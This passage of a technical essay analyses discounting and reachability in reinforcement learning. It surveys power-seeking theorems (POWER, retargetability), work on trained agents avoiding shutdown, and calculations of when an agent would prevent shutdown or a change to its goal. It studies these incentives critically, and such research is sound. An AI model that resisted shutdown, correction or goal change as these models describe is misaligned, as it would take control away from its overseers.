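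Discounting can also provide a conservative test of whether a policy is safe enough. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* replaces the probability of never reaching the target with a discounted sum, which equals 1 − E[γ^τ] in the notation used here. This sum is never lower than the true failure probability, so any policy that passes the discounted test meets the actual failure limit, but some safe policies don't pass. For example, the safe route always reaches the target, but with a failure limit of 5% it fails the test at γ = 0.99 because its discounted score is 9.6%. It passes once γ is above about 0.995.

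## When the target pays repeatedly: reaching, staying and returning

So far, the agent has either stayed at the target forever or collected its reward only once. Suppose instead that it gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the target, and that it can leave or be forced out. It then has a reason to keep the target reachable even after arriving, because it may need to come back.

### The way in and the way back

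Let ρ be the number of steps from one visit to the target until the next. It is 1 if the agent simply stays, and infinite if the agent never returns. An agent that starts outside the target collects nothing until step τ, when it arrives at g, so

V(s) = E[γ^τ] × V(g).

At g the agent collects 1 immediately, and ρ steps later it is in the same position again. So V(g) = 1 + E[γ^ρ] × V(g), which gives

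V(g) = 1/(1 − E[γ^ρ]).

The first formula measures the way in and the second the way back. An appendix to *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) similarly relates the discounted time at a goal to its "hitting time", another name for the arrival time. At γ = 0.99, the value of being at the target depends heavily on how soon the agent can return:

| After each visit, the agent | E[γ^ρ] | V(g) |
|---|---|---|
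| Never returns | 0 | 1 |
| Returns after 10 steps | 0.904 | 10.5 |
| Returns after 2 steps | 0.980 | 50.3 |
| Stays | 0.990 | 100 |

The first row is the arrival reward and the last is the occupancy reward for an absorbing target.

In the building with four rooms, suppose that at each step in the library there is a 1% chance that an alarm sends the agent back to the hall. From there it can walk to the gallery and push at the library door again. At γ = 0.99, being in the library is then worth 97.2. If someone bricks up the entrance to the gallery, the hall becomes a dead end and that value falls to 50.3. The agent therefore has a strong reason to protect a route that it isn't using. The reason is weaker for a less patient agent, since at γ = 0.9 the value falls only from 9.8 to 9.2. Under an arrival reward, an agent already in the library would have no reason to protect the route.

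Repeated reward doesn't by itself change the choice in the two-route example. Both routes end in the same state, so V(g) multiplies the value of each and cancels out of the comparison. The safe route is still better only when γ is above 0.987. The choice can change if the agent's condition on arrival depends on the route.

### Discounted occupancy

These formulas are a special case of a more general quantity, the successor measure, or discounted occupancy. For a given policy and starting state s, it is

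m(s, g) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(the agent is at g after t steps).

This is the value under an occupancy reward, multiplied by 1 − γ. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) includes the factor 1 − γ so that the measure is a probability distribution over states. If there are infinitely many states, such as the possible positions of a robot arm, a probability density replaces the probability at g. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) computes a goal's value by dividing this density by 1 − γ.

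If γ sets a random stopping time, discounted occupancy is the probability that the agent is at the target when the process stops, while the value under an arrival reward is the probability that it has reached the target by then. The two are equal if the agent never leaves the target after arriving, which *GCHR* (2025) assumes to simplify its analysis. ICLR Blogposts points out that without this assumption, an agent maximising discounted occupancy does best to reach the target and stay as long as possible, while an agent solving a shortest path problem only has to arrive quickly.

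*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) puts the discounted time spent in each state, without the factor 1 − γ, into a matrix M, an idea it credits to Dayan (1993). M has a row for each starting state and a column for each target. Each column contains the policy's values when only that target is rewarded. For any other reward function R, the values are MR, a weighted sum of the columns. M describes one fixed policy, so it doesn't directly give the best policy for each target.

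### Immediate or lasting access

Suppose the library now has two kinds of admission. A visitor's pass lets the agent in after 1 step, but the agent has to leave on the next step and can never return. A key takes longer to get, so the agent enters after 5 steps, but it can then stay forever. Because whether the agent can stay depends on how it got in, we split the library into two states, "in the library with a pass" and "in the library with a key". Each gives a reward of 1 per step.

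The pass is worth γ and the key is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ). The key is therefore better when

γ⁴ > 1 − γ,

which holds once γ is above about 0.72. At γ = 0.5, the pass is worth 0.5 and the key 0.06. At γ = 0.9, the pass is worth 0.9 and the key 5.9.

In general, lasting access that begins d steps later is better than a single visit if γᵈ > 1 − γ. The agent will accept a delay of up to 21 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 458 steps at γ = 0.99. If it takes the pass, it is certain to reach the target but also certain to lose it afterwards, and the future reward it gives up is much larger when γ is close to 1.

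Which option is better again depends on the form of the reward. Under an arrival reward, the pass is better at every γ, because only one visit counts. A penalty of 1 per step before the first arrival also favours the pass. If the penalty instead applies whenever the agent is outside the library, including after it leaves, the agent ranks the two options as it would under an occupancy reward.

### When patience favours the gamble

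In this example, patience makes the agent protect its access to the target, but patience can also make an agent risk losing the target forever. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example from linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing tasks such as reaching a region once, reaching it and staying, or returning to it forever. To train an agent, a designer can translate the task into a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress. A run satisfies the task if it visits one of the machine's "accepting" states infinitely often. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state, so these states act as the target.

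In the example, the agent chooses between two routes. One is certain to succeed and then allows a visit every 2 steps. The other succeeds with probability α and then allows a visit on every step, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Counting from the first possible visit, the certain route is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the risky one α/(1 − γ). Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the risky route is better when

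α > 1/(1 + γ).

The table gives the values for α = 0.6.

| Discount factor | Certain route | Risky route, α = 0.6 | Success probability needed to prefer the risky route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 60 | 0.503 |

Voloshin and colleagues state that the agent prefers the risky route at any γ if α is above 1/2, but their formula for the values gives a threshold of 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2 only as γ approaches 1.

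When only a single arrival is rewarded, raising γ eventually makes the agent choose the more reliable route. When repeated visits are rewarded, raising γ can make it choose the riskier one, because (1 − γ)V approaches the average share of time the agent spends at the target. This share is 1/2 on the certain route and α on the risky one, so the risky route is Blackwell optimal whenever α is above 1/2. If the certain route allowed a visit only every 10 steps, an agent with γ close enough to 1 would accept almost a 90% chance of never reaching the target.

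The same thing can happen in the two-route example. Suppose the gamble route leads to an entrance where the agent can stay, while the safe route leads to one the agent can visit only every 2 steps. At γ = 0.99, the gamble is now worth 88.2 and the safe route 45.4. The gamble is better at every discount factor below 1, so raising γ can't make the agent choose the safe route.

Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. If the agent should spend as much time as possible at the target, it is right to gamble. Voloshin and colleagues want the agent to have the highest possible chance of returning forever, however long each return takes, and they call the gamble "catastrophic myopic behavior". "Myopic" is a strange word here, because the agent becomes more willing to gamble as it places more value on the distant future.

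A more patient agent is more willing to take this gamble because it takes the risk only once. Suppose instead that an agent at the target can either stay, with a 1% risk on each step of losing the target forever, or safely leave and return every 2 steps. Staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ) and returning is worth 1/(1 − γ²), so staying is better only when γ is below 0.99. At γ = 0.95, staying is worth 16.8 and returning 10.3, while at γ = 0.999, staying is worth 91 and returning 500. An agent that always stays will eventually lose the target, so a sufficiently patient agent leaves and returns instead.

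### Discounting visits instead of steps

Voloshin and colleagues' remedy is "eventual discounting", which applies γ only on steps when the agent is in an accepting state. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however much time passes between them. A run that makes N visits is worth (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), and a run that returns forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). In their example, the certain route is now worth 1/(1 − γ) and the risky one α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses the certain one at every γ.

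The agent no longer has any reason to hurry, however, so it might never set out, as under an undiscounted arrival reward.

Eventual discounting can also favour a policy that visits the target many times and then can no longer reach it. Suppose one route guarantees 100 visits but then makes the target permanently unreachable, while another has a 60% chance of unlimited visits and otherwise allows none. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 63.4 and the second 60, so the agent chooses the route that is certain to lose the target. At γ = 0.999, the first is worth 95.2 and the second 600, so the agent chooses the second.

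Voloshin and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Let m be the largest average number of visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. The probability that the agent's policy satisfies the task is then below the highest available probability by at most

2 × m × ln(1/γ).

With m = 100, the limit is about 0.2 at γ = 0.999 and 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.99 it is about 2, which is too large to be useful because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If there are finitely many states and actions, m is finite, so the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. With infinitely many policies, m can be infinite. Some policies may then keep visiting the target for as long as anyone could observe and still eventually fail.

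Voloshin and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments, including a version of Pacman and a car that had to keep driving around a circular track. They compared agents with and without a method for reusing experience. Since the designer knows the state machine, the program can take each recorded move and work out what would have happened if the agent had been at a different stage of the task. This clearly sped up learning in every environment except the driving one. Both versions used eventual discounting, so the experiments don't test whether it makes agents more reliable. The researchers mostly judged success by looking at the final paths, because calculating the probability of satisfying a task is still an open problem when there are infinitely many states.

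### Reaching a target and staying safe afterwards

Some tasks require only one visit, but the agent still has to avoid harm afterwards. For example, a plane shouldn't hit the ground after flying through a target area. An arrival reward gives the agent no reason to prevent this, since nothing after the first visit counts. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) address this in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, using methods from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid.

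Their objective uses two numbers for each state. One, r, is positive only inside the target, and the other, q, is positive only outside the hazards. Instead of adding up rewards, the agent maximises

min{ the highest r during the run, the lowest q during the run }.

This is positive exactly when the agent reaches the target and never enters a hazard, before or after. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* uses an earlier "reach-avoid" objective, which ignores hazards after arrival. The paper argues that discounted sums of costs are only proxies for the property a designer wants, while an objective of this kind expresses it exactly.

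Sharpless and colleagues solve the new problem in two stages. First they calculate, for each state, the best safety margin that the agent can maintain forever:

A(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of the lowest q from s onwards.

Then they solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem with min{r(s), A(s)} in place of r(s). For example, a state well inside the target might have r = 2, but if a crash is unavoidable from there and A = −1, the state counts as −1. A state nearer the edge with r = 1 and A = 3 counts as 1, so the agent goes there instead.

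Checking separately that the agent can reach the target and that it can stay safe may miss cases where it can't do both. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of someone swinging a bat at a piñata that a friend is holding. From some positions, the person can hit the piñata or avoid hitting the friend, but not both. The best action can also depend on the past. A robot might have good reason to accept a minor hazard on its way to the target, but not if it has already been there. The policy therefore keeps track of the highest r and lowest q so far, and Sharpless and colleagues prove that no further information about the past would help.

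A similar method handles tasks with two targets. Reaching the first target counts only to the extent that the agent can still reach the second from there. For instance, a boat drifting downriver towards two islands may be able to reach either one but not cross between them against the current.

One experiment compared the new objective with the reach-avoid one in a grid of 80 by 120 cells. The agent drifted steadily upwards and could steer left or right, and there was one obstacle just beyond the target. Under the reach-avoid objective, the agent sometimes entered the target at a point from which a collision was unavoidable. Under the new objective, it chose a path that also let it get past the obstacle.

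They then tested a learning algorithm on four simulated systems:

| System | Task | Hazards after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | Move its head to a point beyond a low ceiling | Falling over or hitting a wall |
| F16 jet | Cross a vertical plane in the air | A boundary straight ahead, and the ground |
| Wheeled robot | Drive to the centre of an area with eight obstacles | The obstacles and outer walls |
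| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | Jump over an obstacle to a target | A second obstacle just beyond |

Each system also had a task with two targets. Sharpless and colleagues compared their algorithm with ten others over 1,000 runs from new starting positions. It came first or second in every task. Most of the other algorithms often either reached the target or stayed safe, but few did both. The new objective alone doesn't explain the result. When they trained the algorithm's safety component without starting it from states the main policy had visited, the algorithm did no better than standard methods.

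The proofs assume a deterministic environment. In a random one, the algorithm averages over possible outcomes, so a positive value no longer guarantees success. If nine runs in ten end with a score of 1 and the tenth with −1, the average is 0.8 even though one run in ten fails. Sharpless and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by adding random disturbances to the half-cheetah's movements and comparing the best of three training runs for each algorithm. On the task of reaching a target and staying safe, their algorithm led by 8% to 22% at moderate noise levels, but at the highest level all the algorithms did equally badly.

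*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) converts the probability of reaching a target within a fixed time, before reaching a hazard, into a sum of rewards that standard algorithms can maximise. The result is a true probability, but hazards after arrival don't affect it.

Discounting causes another problem for these methods. To make learning stable, Sharpless and colleagues mix each state's own score into its value with weight 1 − γ. Suppose there are no hazards nearby, r is 1 in the target and −1 everywhere else, and the agent can reach the target in k steps. The value of the agent's current state is then 2γᵏ − 1, which is negative if k is large enough. At γ = 0.99, any target more than 68 steps away appears unreachable. Sharpless and colleagues reduce the error by raising γ during training, to 0.999 or 0.9995 in the four systems. *Reachability-Preserving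 Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update rule designed to keep the boundary between positive and negative values correct at any γ.

Staying safe is also different from keeping the target reachable. An agent that visits the target once and then enters a harmless room with no exit satisfies Sharpless and colleagues' objective. A designer who wants the agent to be able to return could count every state with no path back to the target as a hazard. The agent would then avoid those states, but it would still have no reason to return.

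## One target and many: which actions keep most targets open

An agent that knows its target has a reason to keep that state reachable, but no reason to do so for any other. Suppose the library in the four-room building has two entrances. The long way in takes two steps from the hall. The short way takes one, but the floor collapses behind the agent and cuts the library off from the other three rooms. If the agent gets 1 for every step in the library and never has to leave, the short way is worth γ/(1 − γ) and the long way γ²/(1 − γ). The short way is better at every γ between 0 and 1, however many rooms the collapse cuts off.

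To show that agents tend to keep many states within reach, we therefore have to compare agents with different targets. Turner and colleagues do this by relabelling states, which means they keep the numbers in a reward function but change which states get them. If the reward is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, relabelling only changes which state gets the 1. This gives one reward function for each possible target state, so "most reward functions" of this kind means "most target states".

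### Six possible targets

Suppose an agent has to leave its starting state by going left or right and can't come back. Left leads to a room with no exit. Right leads to a hub, where the agent can stay or enter one of three further rooms, also without exits. With a reward of 1 per step in the target and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Target state | Going left | Going right | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
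| Start | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Left room | 9 | 0 | Left |
| Hub | 0 | 9 | Right |
| Any one of the three rooms beyond the hub | 0 | 8.1 | Right |

Moving right is the only optimal move for four targets, and moving left is the only optimal move for one. If the target is the start state, the two moves tie, because the agent has already collected the only reward it can get. These counts are the same for any γ between 0 and 1, because every other target lies on only one side of the start, so moving toward it has positive value and moving away has value 0.

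Turner and colleagues call an action better for "most" relabellings if at least as many strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. Ties don't count, so the result here is 4 to 1. "Most" can therefore describe a small share of all targets. With another 1,000 states that neither move could reach, the result would still be 4 to 1, although the choice would matter for only 5 targets in 1,006. The definition also allows equal numbers on each side, so Turner and colleagues give separate conditions under which the reverse comparison fails.

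The majority has no effect on an agent whose target is the left room. It goes left.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as the average value an optimal agent can get from there, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest value any policy achieves from state s, and R(s) is the reward in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

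If each of the six states is equally likely to be the target, the hub's POWER is 4/6, about 0.67, at every γ, and each room without an exit has a POWER of 1/6. The start's POWER is (2 + 3γ)/6, which is 0.78 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 5/6 as γ approaches 1. When there is only one target and γ is close to 1, POWER is roughly the share of possible targets that the agent can still reach and then stay in.

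This average matters to an agent that doesn't yet know its target. In an early version of the paper, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives a new task from time to time and can move around in between. Such an agent does best to wait in the state with the highest average value. If the agent in the six-state example had to leave the start before learning its target, the target would still be reachable with probability 4/6 if it went right and 1/6 if it went left.

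An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most targets. In an example with random rewards from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. Something similar can happen with single targets. Suppose a small lobby opens onto two rooms without exits, and a large lobby opens onto the small lobby and a third room without exits. The agent can enter either lobby from the start but has to move on at the next step. The large lobby has more POWER because all three rooms are reachable from it. But if the target is one of the two rooms off the small lobby, going through the large lobby wastes a step. The small lobby is the better first move for three targets (itself and its two rooms), and the large lobby is better for two (itself and the third room).

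### What the theorems prove

One of the theorems holds for every discount factor, but it requires an exact symmetry. For each policy, Turner and colleagues list the discounted time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every list available after going left into one available after going right, and that no third action leads to the states on either side. Then, for every reward function, including those that reward many states, going right is optimal for at least as many relabellings as going left.

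The six-state example has this symmetry. Swapping the left room with the hub turns "go left and stay" into "go right and stay". If a reward function makes left strictly better, the swapped version makes right strictly better. Each relabelling that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so the relabellings that favour left can't be a majority. A similar pairing shows that the hub has at least as much POWER as the left room for most relabellings.

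The symmetry would break if the agent had to leave the hub after one step, because it could then settle sooner by going left than by going right, and the lists would no longer match. For such cases, Turner and colleagues prove another theorem at γ = 1, where they rank policies by average reward per step, so only the states the agent occupies in the long run count. If the long-run outcomes on the right include a relabelled copy of those on the left, and the two sides don't overlap with other outcomes, going right is average-optimal for at least as many relabellings as going left.

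In the six-state example, γ doesn't affect the choice when the agent has a single target. It can when several states have rewards, because an agent with a low γ may go left for a smaller reward that starts sooner, even though it then can't reach a larger one beyond the hub.

A corollary at γ = 1 is that if an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for each of those states, most relabellings favour ending up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through the state, just as a robot that tends not to idle forever in the centre of a room may cross the centre many times. But an agent can't pass through a state it can never leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid such states. Designers often represent shutdown as a state of this kind. In Pac-Man, a move into a ghost leads only to "game over", while other moves leave thousands of long-run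 outcomes available.

For deterministic environments, the early version gives the proportion of reward functions that make an action optimal, as well as showing when it is a majority. If the reward in each state is an independent draw from the same distribution, every state where the agent can settle is equally likely to have the highest reward. With γ close enough to 1, going right in the six-state example is then optimal for 4/5 of reward functions. In a textbook grid with 11 states where the agent can settle, avoiding any given one of them is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions.

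The later results at γ = 1 don't fully extend to discount factors just below it. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at nearby values. They leave to future work whether the same holds for optimal actions. They also note that irregular randomness can break the similarity between outcomes that their theorems require. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments.

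### Decision-makers that don't optimise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement that the agent act optimally. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting switches its choice from the first set to the second.

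The main example is a version of Pac-Man with three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so an agent that maximises utility stays alive in twice as many cases as it dies.

In general, suppose n different swaps each turn a setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and these swaps never produce the same setting twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements then favour the second set as favour the first. In the six-state example, we can swap the left room's reward with that of the hub or any of the three rooms beyond it, so n = 4, which matches the count of 4 to 1.

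Several very different procedures pass this test, though an agent that chooses death under every setting fails it. An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random gets fruit two times in three, whatever the utilities. Another procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also passes, because moving the lowest utility from death to the cherry makes it choose the cherry.

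The result is so general that it explains little about why an agent stays alive. The random agent usually ends up with fruit because two of the three outcomes are fruit, not because it is keeping fruit available for any purpose. Retargetability is therefore better evidence about what will happen under most settings than about what an agent is trying to do.

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the training process, which may be retargetable, from the trained policy, which may seek power. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable. There is good reason to expect this, since a method that can train an agent to reach whichever room the designer specifies must produce different behaviour when the designer specifies a different room. A method too weak to get an agent to any room beyond the hub may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

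### Goals that training leaves undetermined

Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them at random, so what holds for most relabellings may not hold for real agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond by relabelling only the states that an agent never visits in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training is optimal for that goal. Many goals may fit the same behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the end of every training level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit equally well.

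The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, leading to a final state that it visits only once. Swapping the rewards of two states it didn't visit in training doesn't change what is optimal in training, so the new reward function fits the training as well as the old one.

Let T be the reward in the shutdown state and X the reward in some state that the agent can keep revisiting. Let v be the expected number of visits to the second state, discounted so that the single visit to the shutdown state counts as 1. If shutting down is strictly better than every alternative, then

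T > v × X.

When v is above 1 and rewards are never negative, T is also greater than X. After the swap, the agent can get v × T by avoiding shutdown and only X by shutting down, so it avoids shutdown. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours avoiding it. If n states can be revisited often enough, each such goal has n partners, so goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1.

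The discount factor γ determines which states qualify. If the agent reaches a state d steps later than it would have reached the shutdown state, and can then stay there, v is γᵈ/(1 − γ). The state qualifies if v > 1, the same condition that made the key better than the visitor's pass. As γ rises, this condition holds for longer delays, so more states qualify and the guaranteed majority grows.

The assumption about negative rewards is essential. If every state gives −1, the agent does best to shut down, just as it does best to fail when failure ends a per-step cost. Swapping the rewards of two states doesn't change this, because the penalties are identical.

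Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. This is harder to defend, because training might favour simple goals, or goals that treat new states much like familiar ones. The proof shows that most goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The conclusion that the agent is likely to learn one of them depends on the assumption that all these goals are equally likely.

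### What counts as a separate state

All these majorities depend on how the environment is divided into states. Suppose the agent in the six-state example can tell ten corners of the left room apart and choose which one to stay in. Left is then the only optimal move for ten targets and right for four, although the building hasn't changed.

The two-route example has the same problem. It has 13 states: the start, one state partway along the gamble route, nine along the safe route, the original target and the dead end. At γ = 0.99, the safe route is better for ten of these as targets and the gamble route for two, with a tie for the start. But nine of the ten are steps along the safe route, so the majority comes from the route's length, not its safety. When γ = 1 and the routes are ranked by average reward, states that the agent only passes through no longer count. Each route is then better for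 one target: the safe route for the original target, and the gamble route for the dead end, which only it can reach.

One answer is that once a designer has fixed an agent's sensors and actions, the environment determines which states there are and how they connect, so nobody can choose how to divide them afterwards. If every death in Pac-Man leads to the same screen, and the agent sees only the screen, then death is one state for that agent, not a billion. This makes the count objective for a given agent. But the designer still chooses the sensors, and a different choice can change which action keeps most targets open.

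A harder case is a state that includes a record of every action the agent has chosen. Suppose the two actions "left" and "right" are always available, and the record continues even after the agent is shut down. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible records, of which 512 begin with "left" and 512 with "right". If each record is a possible target, neither first move keeps a majority of targets reachable, however many rooms each one leads to.

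A physical record wouldn't work this way, because a security camera can't record different actions by a robot that has been switched off. Shutdown would therefore reduce the number of possible records. And if the reward depends only on the room, the original majority returns, even with a perfect record. Most reward functions on the larger set of states do depend on the record, though, so this reply needs a reason to give them less weight. One possible reason is that designers are more likely to specify simple rewards, which rarely depend on a complete history of actions. The claim is then about the rewards designers are likely to use, rather than about all relabellings counted equally.

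Thorstad uses this dependence on states to pose a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as stages of counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. With 100 connected states in place of the left room, the count in the six-state example would be 100 to 4 in favour of going left. Either the theorem predicts behaviour, and designers could keep agents from causing harm by giving them access to Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally and treat them like a single shutdown state, and counting states isn't a good way to predict whether it avoids shutdown.

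The theorem's count of targets is correct in the new environment, so Dreamland doesn't refute it. But Dreamland shows how much the prediction depends on treating every state as an equally plausible target, when few designers would want an agent to stay forever at one particular stage of counting sheep.

The theorems are also limited because they treat each state of the world as a single unit, with no parts. Suppose a robot can be in any of five positions in each of three rooms, and one room is behind a locked door. Without the key, the robot can reach only 10 states instead of 15, but counting states doesn't identify the key as the thing worth having. In a strategy game, players can build or destroy almost anything given enough time, so a few quantities such as money and fuel largely determine what they can do later. A theory of which resources agents compete for would have to describe such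 quantities and how they affect distant parts of the world.

The existing theorems are compatible with such a theory. Turner and colleagues note that environments often have repeated parts, such as similar rooms, which produce the symmetries their proofs need. But someone has to know the structure already to find the symmetry, so the theorems are more useful for confirming that an option matters than for discovering which options matter.

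### From useful to pursued

Even if an option would help with most goals, an agent may not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about instrumental convergence. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would likely pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

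Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with a single target has no such competing concerns. Its optimal policy takes whatever route has the highest value, so it will usually pursue what helps it reach the target. The objection that agents don't always pursue what would help them is much stronger for agents with rewards on many states, because for them harm to others can outweigh the benefit of an extra option.

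Thorstad also argues that relabelling goals tells us little about what a particular agent will do. In one of his examples, an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2. Most relabellings would give the 3 to some other state, but this agent still shuts down. We would need to know how it acquired its values to conclude that it could easily have turned out otherwise. He compares the agent with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values is also a relabelling, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have had the swapped values.

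Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some relabellings more likely than others, but that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar give a more specific answer by restricting the argument to unvisited states, where training gives no direct information about the rewards. Thorstad expects such gaps to shrink as more capable systems train on a wider range of situations. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on how much of an agent's later behaviour its training leaves undetermined.

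Even if an agent prefers to keep its options open, it is unclear how far it would go to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

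An agent may prefer the side with more options and still give up those options later. If the target in the six-state example is one of the rooms beyond the hub, the agent first goes right, which keeps four targets reachable. On its next move it enters the room and can never reach the other three.

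## When shutdown or a changed goal would put the target out of reach

Turner and colleagues counted targets and found that, for most of them, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown. For an agent with one known target, we can calculate directly whether it should avoid shutdown, and the same calculation covers a change to its goal. To do this, we let the state record which room the agent is in, which target it is pursuing, and whether it is running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) uses a similar model, in which each state has a goal part and an environment part, and the current goal determines what the agent does.

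An agent switched off in the hall can't act, so it is in a dead end unless somebody switches it on again. Changing its target from the library to the gallery has a similar effect, even though the library stays reachable. The agent will now follow the best policy for its new target, which is to walk to the gallery and stay there. Under the old reward, that policy is worth 0, the same as being in the cellar.

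An agent rewarded for reaching the library therefore has a reason to keep its current goal, even though it gets no reward for having that goal. This is goal-content integrity, derived from reachability, and it depends on where the new goal would lead. If the new target were a room beyond the library, the agent would still pass through the library and collect the arrival reward. Under an occupancy reward, it would collect 1 for the single step it spent there and lose the reward for staying.

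### When prevention is worth the delay

Suppose the target is n steps away and there is a probability u that someone will change the agent's goal or shut it down before it arrives. The agent can rule this out by spending c extra steps. Under an arrival reward, going directly is worth (1 − u)γⁿ and preventing the change first is worth γⁿ⁺ᶜ, so prevention is optimal when

γᶜ > 1 − u.

For u = 0.1 and c = 5, γ must be above 0.9^(1/5), or about 0.979. The distance to the target cancels out. The table gives the largest number of extra steps the agent will take for prevention.

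| Discount factor | u = 0.02 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 105 | 692 |

This is the same condition as for the two routes, with shutdown in place of the dead end. An agent patient enough to take eight extra steps to avoid a 10% risk of the cellar will do the same to avoid a 10% risk of shutdown. A designer can't use the discount factor to make the agent avoid one risk and ignore the other.

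If the risk is u on every step until arrival, the agent has more reason to prevent the interruption when the target is farther away. Going directly to a target n steps away is worth (1 − u)ⁿγⁿ, so prevention is optimal when γᶜ > (1 − u)ⁿ, assuming there is no risk during the c extra steps it takes. With a 1% risk per step and c = 5, prevention is optimal if γ is above 0.980 for a target 10 steps away, or above 0.818 for one 100 steps away.

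An agent already at the target has future reward to lose only under an occupancy reward, which it receives for every step it spends there. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown on each step, staying at the target is worth 50.3. Leaving to remove the risk and returning c steps later is worth 1 + 100 × 0.99ᶜ. If the trip is free of risk, the agent will leave if it can return within 70 steps.

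### Which agents protect their goals

Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three ways of calculating value.

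In the model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the agent's utility function (which plays the role of the reward function) for the next step. Suppose the agent is in the hall of the four-room building, with γ = 0.9 and an arrival reward, and can change its target from the library to the gallery without a penalty.

| Type of agent | Whose actions it predicts | Which goal it judges them by | Value of keeping the library | Value of switching to the gallery |
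|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its future self's | Present | 0.74 | 0 |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | Present | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hedonistic | Either | Future | 0.74 | 0.9 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. The ignorant agent expects to walk to the library however it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to changing its goal. The hedonistic agent switches its goal to the gallery because the gallery is closer. It could do even better by adopting a utility function that gives 1 in every situation, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

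Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves the goal unchanged, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Their theorem covers every optimal policy.

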